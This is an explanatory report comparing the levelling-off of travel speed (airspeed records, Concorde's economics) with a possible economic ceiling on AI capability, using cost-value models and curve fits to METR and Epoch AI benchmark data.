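# Whether AI capability faces an economic ceiling like the one on travel speed

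## What stopped travel speed from rising, and what is being compared with it?

An economic ceiling is a level of performance that engineers could exceed but do not, because the gain would cost more than anyone will pay for it. Passenger travel is the usual example. From the first steam railways until about 1970, each generation travelled much faster than the one before. Then the rise stopped, although engineers knew how to go faster and a few aircraft did. Today's airliners cross the Atlantic at roughly the same speed as the jets of the 1960s. Several writers have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) will also reach a point where better systems are possible but not worth building, and the answer depends on why travel speed stopped rising.

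### The record, and a forecast that extended it

The airspeed record for crewed aircraft has followed an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. The Wright brothers flew at about 50 km/h in 1903. A Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h in 1939, a British Fairey Delta 1,822 km/h in 1956 and an American Lockheed YF-12A 3,331 km/h in 1965. In July 1976 a closely related Lockheed, the SR-71, reached 3,530 km/h, only 6% faster, and no crewed jet has officially beaten that record since.

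Crewed spacecraft stopped getting faster even earlier. Apollo 10's three astronauts returned from the Moon at 39,897 km/h in May 1969, and Ars Technica's *The fastest humans in the galaxy just got a spiffy patch* (2026) confirms that they still hold the record. The Artemis II crew, who flew round the Moon in April 2026, returned about 200 km/h slower by NASA's figures. One of them reported a much higher reading on the onboard screens, according to NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot*, but NASA had not confirmed it. Airline passengers now travel more slowly than they once could. The fastest airline flight from New York to London took 173 minutes, in 1996. The Independent compares it with an unusually fast flight in January 2026 that took 340 minutes.

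Few forecasters of the early 1960s expected travel speed to stop rising. In May 1961 G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, published "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative". In the abridged reprint, *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, he plots the top speed of vehicles against the date. People walked at 4 miles an hour and rode horses at 30. Trains went from 10 miles an hour in 1830 to 128 in 1905. Aeroplanes began at 30 in 1903, reached 500 in the late 1930s and passed the speed of sound in 1947.

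Stine then redrew the graph with a logarithmic scale for speed, on which steady percentage growth makes a straight line. His line still bent upwards, which meant the growth rate was itself growing. A curve of that kind can reach infinity by a definite date. For example, if speed doubles after sixteen years, then after eight more, then four, two, one and so on, it doubles infinitely many times within thirty-two years. Stine predicted that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds" in 1982, and he worried that this was too cautious.

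By Stine's account, the US Air Force's research office drew the same curve in 1953 and correctly predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. But Stine used trend curves to conclude that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and that by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the sun gives out.

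Gregory Sullivan, in the mailing-list post *PREDICTION* (1996), called Stine's speed forecast "deeply flawed", though he still thought the article essential reading. The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick, in *STINE* (1997), objected that the graph joined four or five unrelated histories, since horses, trains and rockets have little in common except that people ride in them. The objection is fair, but Stine had partly seen this himself. He noted that the speed of each kind of vehicle rose sharply and then levelled off before a new kind took over, but he assumed that somebody would always build the next one.

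Physics does not explain where the rise ended either. Nothing material can travel faster than light, so the forecast was bound to fail eventually, but Apollo 10 reached only about one 27,000th of that speed.

The opposite forecast, that progress would flatten, had a poor reputation at the time. In a 1967 passage reprinted in *Conservatives*, F. H. Clauser mocked engineers who looked at the problems in front of them and imagined "a natural barrier ahead". He wrote that such engineers had nearly always been wrong, and gave aircraft speed as one example. The airspeed record stopped rising within about ten years of that passage.

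### Why each gain in speed is worth less than the last

The benefit of speed to a traveller is the time it saves, which can't exceed the time the journey takes. For example, a passenger on a 5,600 km flight, roughly the distance from London to New York, might value an hour at $100.

| Speed (km/h) | Flight time (hours) | Hours saved by this step | Value of this step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 6.2 | | |
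| 1,800 | 3.1 | 3.1 | $311 |
| 3,600 | 1.6 | 1.6 | $156 |
| 7,200 | 0.8 | 0.8 | $78 |
| Instant | 0 | 0.8 | $78 |

Each doubling of speed saves half as much time as the one before, so no number of doublings can save more than the original 6.2 hours. This passenger would therefore pay at most about $620 more for instant travel than for the 900 km/h flight, and half of that is for the first doubling. The most a buyer would pay for a good, or for an improvement in it, is called their willingness to pay.

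Each further increase in speed saves less time. At 900 km/h, flying 1 km/h faster shortens the trip by 25 seconds, but at 3,600 km/h it saves less than two seconds. This report will say that speed has saturating value, meaning that its value keeps rising with performance but by ever smaller amounts, towards a fixed limit. The limit is higher for a richer passenger ($6,200 at $1,000 an hour) or a longer route, but the gains shrink in the same way.

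A faster aircraft doesn't shorten the time passengers spend getting to the airport, queueing and getting away again. With four hours on the ground, doubling the speed from 900 to 1,800 km/h cuts the door-to-door time from 10.2 hours to 7.1, or by 30% rather than half. However, the table counts only trips that people would have made anyway. With a fast enough aircraft, a Londoner could go to New York for a lunch meeting and sleep at home, and the table leaves out the value of such new trips. So $620 is a limit on what speed adds to a given journey, and the total value of fast travel could be larger if people made many new journeys.

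### Why the cost climbs

Air and water resist a moving vehicle with a force, drag, that grows roughly with the square of speed. At twice the speed the vehicle runs into twice as much air each second, and runs into it twice as hard. The fuel needed for each kilometre depends on the force over that kilometre, so it grows with the square of speed too. Adding the cost of the passenger's time gives

cost per kilometre = h/v + kv²

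where v is the speed, h is the hourly value of time and k is a constant that covers the price of fuel and the efficiency of the vehicle. The first term falls as speed rises, because each kilometre takes less time. The second term rises. The total is lowest where a small increase in speed saves exactly as much in time as it adds in fuel. In calculus terms, the slope −h/v² + 2kv must equal zero, which gives

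best speed = ∛(h/2k)

The best speed rises only with the cube root of the value of time. If the value of time doubles, the best speed rises by 26%, since the cube root of 2 is about 1.26. For travelling twice as fast to be worthwhile, the value of time has to rise eightfold. Halving k, through cheaper fuel or a more efficient engine, also raises the best speed by only 26%.

Suppose 900 km/h is the best speed for the passenger who values an hour at $100. Over 5,600 km, the time costs $622 and the fuel $311, for a total of $933. At 1,800 km/h, the time costs $311 and the fuel $1,244, for a total of $1,555. The passenger pays $933 more for fuel to save $311 worth of time. At 3,600 km/h, the total is more than $5,100, nearly all of it fuel. For 1,800 km/h to be the best speed, a passenger would have to value an hour at $800.

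Cargo ships fit this reasoning well. A ship that slows from 27 knots to 18 should burn 56% less fuel over the same distance under the square law, and the engine maker Wärtsilä calculates a saving of 59%. Container lines began to run their ships well below full speed in 2007, as fuel oil rose towards $700 a tonne, and nearly all of them did so by 2010. The engines had not changed, but the most economical speed had fallen because fuel cost more. An economic ceiling can therefore rise or fall with prices, unlike a physical limit.

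### Where aircraft depart from the formula

Aircraft follow the square law only loosely. A fast aircraft can climb to thinner air, where it has less to push aside. It also has to hold up its own weight, and in level flight the thrust it needs equals its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, the lift its wings produce for each unit of drag. Fuel use per kilometre depends on that ratio and on the engines, and a designer who picks the right altitude can keep fuel use from rising with the square of speed.

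The bigger departure from the formula comes near Mach 1, the speed of sound, where the aircraft starts to make shock waves that cause a new kind of drag. The drag coefficient, which measures how much a given shape resists the air, peaks at about four times its subsonic value, then falls to only about 20% above that value by Mach 2.5. So the cost of flying faster rises steeply near Mach 1, instead of smoothly as in the formula, and airliners cruise just below that speed. Flying remains expensive beyond Mach 1 because wings work less well at supersonic speed. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, had a lift-to-drag ratio of about 7, against 17 for the Boeing 747.

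Heat also limits speed. Friction with the air warms an aircraft's skin, and Concorde's aluminium alloy could withstand no more than 127°C over its working life, which held the cruising speed to about Mach 2. A much faster aircraft would have needed harder and more expensive metals.

### Concorde as a test

Concorde carried paying passengers from 1976 to 2003, so the argument can be checked against its operating figures. According to British Airways' *Celebrating Concorde*, it had 100 seats, cruised at 2,160 km/h, and flew from London to New York in just under three and a half hours instead of about eight. It burned 25,629 litres of fuel an hour, which is nearly 90,000 litres for a crossing, or about 900 for each seat.

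Figures from the 1970s put a full Concorde at 15.8 passenger-miles per gallon, against 33.3 for the Boeing 707, an airliner of the late 1950s, and 46.4 for the new and much larger 747. Concorde used two to three times as much fuel per passenger as these rivals. The square law would have predicted nearly six times as much, so thin air and efficient engines saved a good deal of fuel. The two Boeing figures also show a problem that the formula leaves out, which is that the slower alternative got cheaper while Concorde was in development.

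The aircraft also flew about half empty on average. British Airways says it carried just over 2.5 million passengers on just under 50,000 flights, or about 50 people per flight on an aircraft with 100 seats.

Concorde fares started fairly low but rose. In 1976, according to Heritage Concorde, a ticket cost the first-class fare plus 20%. In 2003, BBC News reported that a return across the Atlantic cost about £8,000, against roughly £3,000 for a much more comfortable seat on an ordinary jet. TravelMole's *Last chance for Concorde flights* lists returns at up to £8,292 in the final weeks. Concorde saved about four and a half hours each way, so passengers paid an extra £5,000 to save nine hours, or about £550 per hour.

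Other comparisons give different prices per hour saved, but the price remains high. The Independent's *Boom boom bust*, from about 1997, compares Concorde with a last-minute discount ticket at £371 and finds a difference of £6,000, or nearly £670 for each hour saved. A forum post, *Doing some research; how full were Concorde flights?*, quotes a US Congressional Research Service report that put Concorde's fare at about twice the subsonic first-class fare. If that second-hand figure is right, the price falls to around £440 an hour. Few people value their time that highly, and those who do can work or sleep in a first-class seat, so they don't lose all the extra hours a slower flight takes.

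Enough passengers paid to fly at Mach 2 to cover the running costs of a handful of Concordes on one or two routes. British Airways' Concorde fleet became profitable in 1982, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASP's Cost to Soar Beyond SST*, and BBC News reports an estimated operating profit of £20 million a year on the New York route.

Concorde came nowhere near recovering its development cost. In 1962 the British and French governments expected development to cost £70 million, but the final bill was over £1.3 billion, according to *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019). A minister gave the House of Commons a more exact figure, recorded in Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament. He said the manufacturers had spent £1,126 million on development at the prices of the time, £574 million of it in Britain and £552 million in France. They built twenty aircraft,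 of which seven entered service with British Airways and seven with Air France, according to BAE Systems' *BAC Concorde*. Development therefore cost about £80 million for each aircraft in service. It would have cost about £3 million per aircraft if the makers had sold the 350 they once forecast.

Concorde lost money even before development costs were counted. Hansard (1980) shows that by the end of 1979 the British manufacturers had spent £366 million on production and taken in £146 million from sales of aircraft, engines and spares. The French manufacturers had spent 3,386 million francs and taken in 1,552 million. *When Missions Fail* (2023) reports that David Henderson, an economist who had worked on aviation in the British government, calculated in 1977 that Concorde and a British nuclear reactor programme had together lost the equivalent of around £33 billion in 2023 prices.

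Concorde's fares covered its operating costs but not its development costs, so an airline could run it at a profit once governments had written off the development money. No company that had to recover the whole cost from passengers would have built it, and none built a successor. British Airways announced the fleet's retirement in April 2003, citing falling passenger revenue and rising maintenance costs, according to Breaking Travel News' *Concorde* (2003).

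Regulation, as well as cost, held back supersonic travel. A supersonic aircraft creates a sonic boom that is heard along the ground beneath it, and the United States banned airliners from flying over land at supersonic speed, which left Concorde with ocean routes. BAE Systems, the successor to Concorde's British maker, regards American restrictions as perhaps the biggest problem. The oil crisis that began in October 1973 then made Concorde, which burned a lot of fuel, more expensive to run.

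The oil crisis cannot explain the collapse in Concorde orders. Sixteen airlines held options on 74 Concordes at the time of the first flight in 1969, but the most important American customers, Pan Am and TWA, dropped theirs on 31 January 1973, more than eight months before the crisis. The bans on supersonic flight over land, imposed because of the sonic boom, are harder to rule out as a cause. With routes across America and Asia, the makers might have sold many more aircraft and spread the development cost over them. To the extent that Concorde failed because of these legal limits, its failure is weaker evidence for an economic ceiling than people often suppose.

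Politics also helped to raise speeds. The British government tried to withdraw from Concorde in 1964 but gave up after France broke off diplomatic communication. The two governments then paid for an aircraft that the market would not have produced, just as the US government paid for the SR-71 to spy and for Apollo to reach the Moon first. An economic ceiling limits only buyers who weigh costs against benefits in the usual way, and a state with other motives can exceed it for as long as it keeps paying.

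The ceiling on travel speed may yet rise. An American company, Boom Technology, is developing a supersonic airliner called Overture, which could enter service around 2029. It is meant to fly from London to New York in three and a quarter hours, about as long as an ordinary Concorde crossing took half a century earlier.

### What takes the place of speed in the comparison

The report compares travel speed with the ability of AI models, which might also stop improving. A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers. Another program has adjusted these numbers, example by example, until the model turns an input such as a question into a useful output such as an answer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models like this. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date.

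AI companies face the same two kinds of cost as Concorde's builders and operators. They pay for training, the computation that produces a model, before anyone uses the model, just as Britain and France paid to develop Concorde before anyone bought a ticket. They also pay for inference, the computation that runs the finished model, each time it is used, just as airlines paid for fuel on every flight.

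Companies measure and bill that use in tokens. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word letter is about 1,000 tokens. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the customer normally pays for those tokens too. The same job can therefore cost very different amounts on two models with the same price per token.

AI capability has no natural unit like the kilometre per hour, so people most often compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks stop at 100%, and two models that both score close to that may still differ a great deal on harder work. Another measure, the time horizon, has no fixed maximum. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%, where length means how long a skilled person takes. At 50% reliability, a model with a time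 horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them in a few minutes.

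## What would the same kind of ceiling mean for AI?

Writers were comparing computers with aircraft before today's AI models existed. An early example is Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), a talk that the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave to web designers. He begins with Boeing in the mid-1960s, when its most ambitious engineers were working on the 2707, an airliner meant to fly at almost three times the speed of sound. Boeing left the 747 to what Cegłowski calls its B team, and expected airlines to use it as a stopgap and then as a freighter. Pan Am had over 90,000 names on its waiting list for flights to the Moon.

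Airliner speeds had risen from 170 km/h in the 1920s to 333 in the 1930s, 480 in the 1940s and nearly 1,000 with the 707, so a Boeing engineer of that time had good reason to expect more speed. Yet in 2014 Boeing's newest airliner, the 787, flew slower than the 707. Cegłowski blames rising costs and side effects such as sonic booms and ozone damage, and adds that existing aircraft were good enough for nearly everyone.

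He then applied the story to computers. Chip makers kept raising clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, until about 2005, when heat became an obstacle. Intel had been working on a 7 GHz chip that gave off 150 watts, but switched to putting several processors on each chip. Meanwhile, buyers moved to laptops and phones that were less powerful than their old desktops. Cegłowski said that Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor, just as Boeing could build a Mach 3 airliner, but that neither would bother. He predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like the internet of 2014.

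The parable works well for clock speed, but the same talk dismissed AI. Cegłowski described the state of the art as a simulation of a worm with 302 neurons, and said that serious researchers considered progress slow and linear. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than nine years later. Correctly seeing one measure of computing level off did not help him predict that another was about to climb.

### Narayanan's forecast and what happened next

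In May 2024 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, applied the comparison to AI. He argued in a thread of social media posts that scaling had more likely than not already reached its limit. Scaling means improving a model by making it larger and training it on more data with more computation, and it had driven most of the recent progress.

The forecast looked reasonable at the time. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and the best model of May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 129. That was a gain of less than three points in fourteen months, well within the margin of error. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, no model since GPT-4 has held first place for a third as long.

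Then progress sped up. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162, nearly 34 points above GPT-4o. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Other models improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, a month before the thread.

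The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown too. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures time horizons on software tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) forecast in January that the longest 50% time horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. A model released within weeks of the forecast scored about 12 hours, though the uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported METR's newest result, that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

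Narayanan was therefore wrong if he meant that AI was about to stop improving. His narrower claim about scaling is harder to judge, because developers found another way to improve models. Reasoning models gain much of their ability from extra computation during inference and from training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Stine had noticed a similar pattern in vehicles, where the speed of each kind levelled off and another kind took over.

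Narayanan soon became more cautious. By the end of 2024, he, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was premature to declare scaling dead. They expected rapid gains from extra computation at inference, mainly in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. They also repeated their earlier argument that the future of scaling depends mostly on whether it makes business sense and much less on whether it is technically possible. The failed forecast does not refute that argument, which is the part of Narayanan's view that concerns an economic ceiling.

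A Taipei Times column from the same autumn (2024) drew a more hopeful lesson from aircraft. It pointed out that airliners have become far safer, cheaper to run and more fuel-efficient since the 1960s, although they are hardly any faster. If AI capability levelled off, developers might likewise put their effort into other qualities, such as safety.

### Raffel's question about the next improvement

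In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) retells Cegłowski's parable and asks whether language models will face a similar ceiling. Raffel accepts that they may continue to improve, but suggests that at some point the next improvement may not be worth an exponentially rising price, especially once energy use is counted. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model grows about fivefold each year, and leaked financial documents put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion.

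Raffel gives the example of the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Fable to fix a small visual fault in an app. The model spent a great deal of time and computation building its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then fixed the fault by changing two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better. A model also doesn't need to be able to settle Paul Erdős's mathematical conjectures to provide a taco recipe. By many reports, small models that run on an ordinary home computer are already nearly as useful for programming as the best models of late 2025. Raffel therefore suspects that developers should work on shrinking models that are good enough instead of building larger ones.

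Although these examples show that the best model is often the wrong purchase, some buyers may still need a better one. Most air passengers had no use for Concorde, but it would have broken even if the rest had paid enough to cover its development cost. Whether AI faces a similar ceiling depends on how many buyers have work that only a better model can do, and how much they would pay for it.

Plenty of such work seems to remain. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index. An employer in that position might still pay a lot for the next improvement. Raffel finds it hard to imagine groundbreaking benefits in areas where models are already helpful, but such benefits could come from the jobs they still fail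 at.

### Three different predictions

People who expect AI to plateau may mean that capability will stop rising, that it will keep rising but few customers will buy the best models, or only that it will rise more slowly. Evidence for one of these predictions often doesn't support the others.

If AI capability stopped improving completely, the pattern would look like airliner speeds after 1970. It would count as an economic ceiling only if cost were the reason. If researchers ran out of ideas, capability would stop improving even though buyers wanted more and could pay for it. The two cases are sometimes hard to tell apart. For example, developers have already used most of the readily available text, but they can pay for more data, much as Concorde's makers could have built a faster plane with more expensive metals. A shortage of data would then be one reason costs rise.

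Concorde's years in service fit the prediction that few will buy the best technology, and there are signs of the same pattern in AI. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that for many tasks Claude Fable 5.2, a successor to Fable 5, is already not worth its price. Their benchmark therefore leaves out industries such as government and real estate and covers eleven fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology and quantitative trading. But they do not expect progress to end. A small group of buyers can fund the development of the best models if each buyer gains enough from them.

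Low demand today may also have temporary causes. Narayanan and colleagues argue that companies take years to turn a new ability into a useful product, and customers take even longer to adopt it, so that even existing abilities go largely unused. A firm that has not worked out what to do with last year's model will see little point in this year's. Its position differs from that of a traveller who has tried Concorde and decided that the hours saved were not worth the fare.

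A slowdown is the weakest of the three predictions. In *The Great Intelligence Plateau*, the blogger noamsmall (2026) compares recent AI progress to running in sand, because every step takes more effort, and cites Concorde as a precedent for spending that buys too little. noamsmall reports that OpenAI's yearly revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to $20 billion at the end of 2025, but attributes this to customers finding uses for existing models. The index scores do not show a slowdown so far. Even if progress slowed, capability could still pass any given level, only later. The airspeed record also does not help predict when a slowdown would come. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander agrees that the record stopped rising partly for economic reasons but denies that this shows when AI's curve will bend.

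### Does the size of the prize matter?

Critics of the comparison argued early on that AI offers far larger returns than a few saved hours. A system that could do most office work would be worth a large part of the world's wages. Some critics added that many people building AI want more than money and pursue it with almost religious fervour. The pharaohs built pyramids without asking whether they would be profitable. Aviation also offers some support for this second point, since politics kept the Concorde programme going.

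The first point is surely right about the total value of AI, but a buyer deciding whether to upgrade to a better model compares the extra cost with the extra value. Even a very valuable technology can reach a level where the next improvement adds little. Clean drinking water is worth more than Concorde ever was, but hardly anyone would pay double to make it slightly cleaner.

### A simple model of cost and value

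A small mathematical model can separate the effect of total value from the effects of rising costs and technical progress. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Count capability, c, in equal steps and time, t, in years. Suppose that reaching capability c at date t costs

cost = K·exp(ac − gt)

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. K is the cost at the start, a is the rate at which cost climbs with capability, and g is the rate at which technical progress lowers the cost of any given level. If each step quadruples the cost, then a is the natural logarithm of 4 (ln 4), about 1.39. If progress cuts the cost of every level to a quarter each year, then g is also ln 4.

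Suppose also that capability c is worth W·exp(bc) to the buyer, so that each step multiplies value by a fixed factor. The buyer wants the largest gap between value and cost. As with the best speed for an aircraft, that happens where a slight improvement adds exactly as much value as cost:

bW·exp(bc) = aK·exp(ac − gt)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

best capability = (gt + ln(bW/aK)) / (a − b)

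Only gt changes with time, so the best level rises by g/(a − b) steps a year. If each step quadruples cost and doubles value, and costs fall fourfold a year, the best level rises by ln 4/ln 2, or two steps a year. Two steps multiply the cost by 16 and the year's fall in costs divides it by 4, so the buyer pays four times as much for something worth four times as much. If costs fell only 1.2-fold a year, the best level would rise by about a quarter of a step a year.

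This formula holds when b is smaller than a, meaning that value grows more slowly than cost. If b is equal to or larger than a, the buyer's gain keeps growing with capability once the purchase is worthwhile, so the buyer stops only when money, chips or electricity run out.

Now suppose that value saturates, as the value of speed does. Let capability c be worth V(1 − exp(−dc)), which approaches the limit V but never reaches it. The same reasoning gives

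best capability = (gt + ln(dV/aK)) / (a + d)

which rises by g/(a + d) steps a year. If d is ln 2, each step closes half of the remaining gap to V. With fourfold falls in cost, the best level still rises by two thirds of a step a year.

These are the same numbers as for the airline passenger under the square law, with one step of capability corresponding to one doubling of speed. If the cost of flying at a given speed had fallen fourfold every year, the best speed would have risen by 59% every year. Real progress was much slower. A full Boeing 747 carried its passengers about 39% further on each gallon than a 707 did, which raises the best speed in the formula by only 12%. The extra drag near Mach 1 made even that gain hard to use.

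The table shows how much the best level rises under different assumptions. In every case, each step quadruples the cost. The 2.8-fold row matches an Epoch AI estimate, cited by Raffel, that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

| Yearly fall in cost | Steps a year if each step doubles value | Steps a year if value saturates |
| --- | --- | --- |
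| Fourfold | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.8-fold | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2-fold | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Saturating value slows the rise in the best level but does not stop it while costs keep falling quickly, and slow cost reduction does not quite stop it if value keeps doubling. When value saturates and costs fall only 1.2-fold a year, the best level rises by one step in about eleven years, which most people would call a plateau. A lasting plateau therefore needs both of the conditions that aviation met. Value must level off, or at least grow more slowly than cost, and cost reduction must stall.

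In this model, larger returns from AI raise the ceiling once but don't change how fast it rises each year afterwards. Making W ten times larger raises the best level by 3.3 steps in the doubling case, and making V ten times larger raises it by 1.1 steps in the saturating case. The yearly rise changes only if there is a change in how value grows with capability or in how fast costs fall.

If costs fall fourfold a year, a buyer's spending rises fourfold a year when value doubles with each step, but falls by 37% a year when value saturates. In the second case, the buyer moves up only two thirds of a step a year, which raises the cost 2.5-fold, while progress divides it by four. If customers kept moving to better models while paying less for them, that would be a sign of saturating value, although total spending on AI could still grow as new customers arrived.

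The model leaves out a lot. It combines training and inference costs, although a developer can spread only training costs over many customers. It assumes a single buyer, but a law firm and a person looking for a recipe value the same improvement very differently. It also treats g as fixed, although falling costs depend on research that somebody has to fund. If companies lost interest in better AI models, they might also spend less on making them cheap, so both conditions for a plateau could occur together.

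Work on efficiency could also raise the ceiling. Raffel wants developers to concentrate on getting the same performance from smaller models. Methods that do this would lower the cost of a given level of capability, and if they also worked on the largest models, they would make a more capable model worth buying.

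## Can the shape of the capability curve show that a ceiling is near?

A forecaster using the cost and value model has to know how fast costs fall and how value grows with capability, and both are hard to measure. It would be much easier to plot capability against time and look for a bend. Researchers who have tried this disagree about what they see, because a curve that will level off looks almost the same as one that will keep climbing until the first curve is well on the way to its limit.

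### Why the two curves look alike at first

An exponential curve grows by the same percentage every year. The standard S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid or logistic curve, has the formula

h(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

where t is the date, L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate at the start and m is the date when the curve reaches half of L. That date is also its inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and begins to flatten. Long before m, the exp term is far larger than 1, so dropping the 1 changes almost nothing. What remains is L·exp(k(t − m)), an ordinary exponential.

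The percentage by which the S-curve is below that exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% lower, at 10% it is 10% lower, and at the inflection point, which is half the ceiling, it is 50% lower. The table shows three curves that all start at a time horizon of about one hour and at first double every four months.

| Years from start | Exponential (hours) | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours |
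| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 3 | 512 | 339 | 84 |

After a year the three curves are still within 8% of one another, and real measurements are much less precise than that. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model of November 2025, at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. Someone with only the first year's data could not tell whether the ceiling was 100 hours, 1,000 hours or absent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that when only the left side of an S-curve is available, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

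### Fitting an S-curve to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau might be close. They used METR's time horizons for fifteen models, each among the best of its day, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had fitted an exponential to its data, with the horizon doubling every seven months, and had reported that an S-curve would put the inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted their own S-curve and got an inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

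That date implies a low ceiling, because a logistic curve is halfway to its limit at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months later with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. A curve with that inflection date that passes near GPT-5's time horizon must level off below about four and a half hours.

The fitted curve depends heavily on how the fit weighs errors. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. A 10% miss is then 16 minutes for a model with a 160-minute horizon and 24 seconds for one with a 4-minute horizon, and after squaring, the first miss counts 1,600 times as much. The most recent models therefore largely determine the curve. Eight of the fifteen came out between September 2024 and November 2025, and their horizons rose in nearly a straight line.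 The middle of an S-curve is also nearly straight, so the best-fitting S-curve has its middle there.

The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The paper concedes that this comparison is unfair, because METR fitted its curve by minimising a different error. The comparison also tests each curve on the data used to fit it, which usually favours curves with more adjustable parameters.

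The paper's other model splits capability into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, "base" is what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and "reasoning" is what writing it out adds. Base and reasoning each follow their own S-curve. In the fit, the base curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of successive S-curves keeps rising steeply until the last one bends, then levels off. On this view, reasoning models took over as base models flattened, and progress will stop unless someone finds the next breakthrough.

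Ge and colleagues also say that the capability curve for base models flattened because scaling them had become prohibitively expensive. That would be an economic ceiling on one method of improving AI, but the paper has no cost figures to support the claim. They present their analysis as a plausible alternative to METR's, not as a forecast, and accept that exponential growth may continue.

Later models soon passed the ceiling implied by the simple S-curve. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, although it was not among the fifteen. Claude Opus 4.6, the 12-hour model that Cotra discusses, followed in February, and even the bottom of its range is above the ceiling. METR had switched to a larger set of tasks by then, so the comparison is rough. But by November the best models could finish tasks about a working week long, roughly nine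 times the ceiling.

METR's original exponential was too low as well. A doubling every seven months from 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025 gives less than six hours by July 2026. The two-part model stays close to that exponential until July, so its forecast was also too low for Opus 4.6. Ge and colleagues were right that the data they had were compatible with a plateau, but those data were also compatible with the much faster growth that followed.

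### Testing for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a harder test. Epoch's researchers fitted each candidate curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the following months, then added one more observation and repeated this. They decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over six months. Ranking by prediction error guards against choosing a curve that fits past data well but predicts badly.

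They fitted eight curves to four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. Progress had sped up on the first three. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

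WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The result is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but weaker evidence about a ceiling. None of the eight curves levels off towards a limit, although one can change slope once, in either direction. The three measures that accelerated also concentrate on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose answers are harder to check.

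The two studies largely agree about the past. Both attribute the recent rise to reasoning models, which Ge and colleagues describe as a new S-curve and Epoch AI as a steeper line. Their accounts would diverge only once the gains from reasoning ran out, and that had not happened by November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe that score as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

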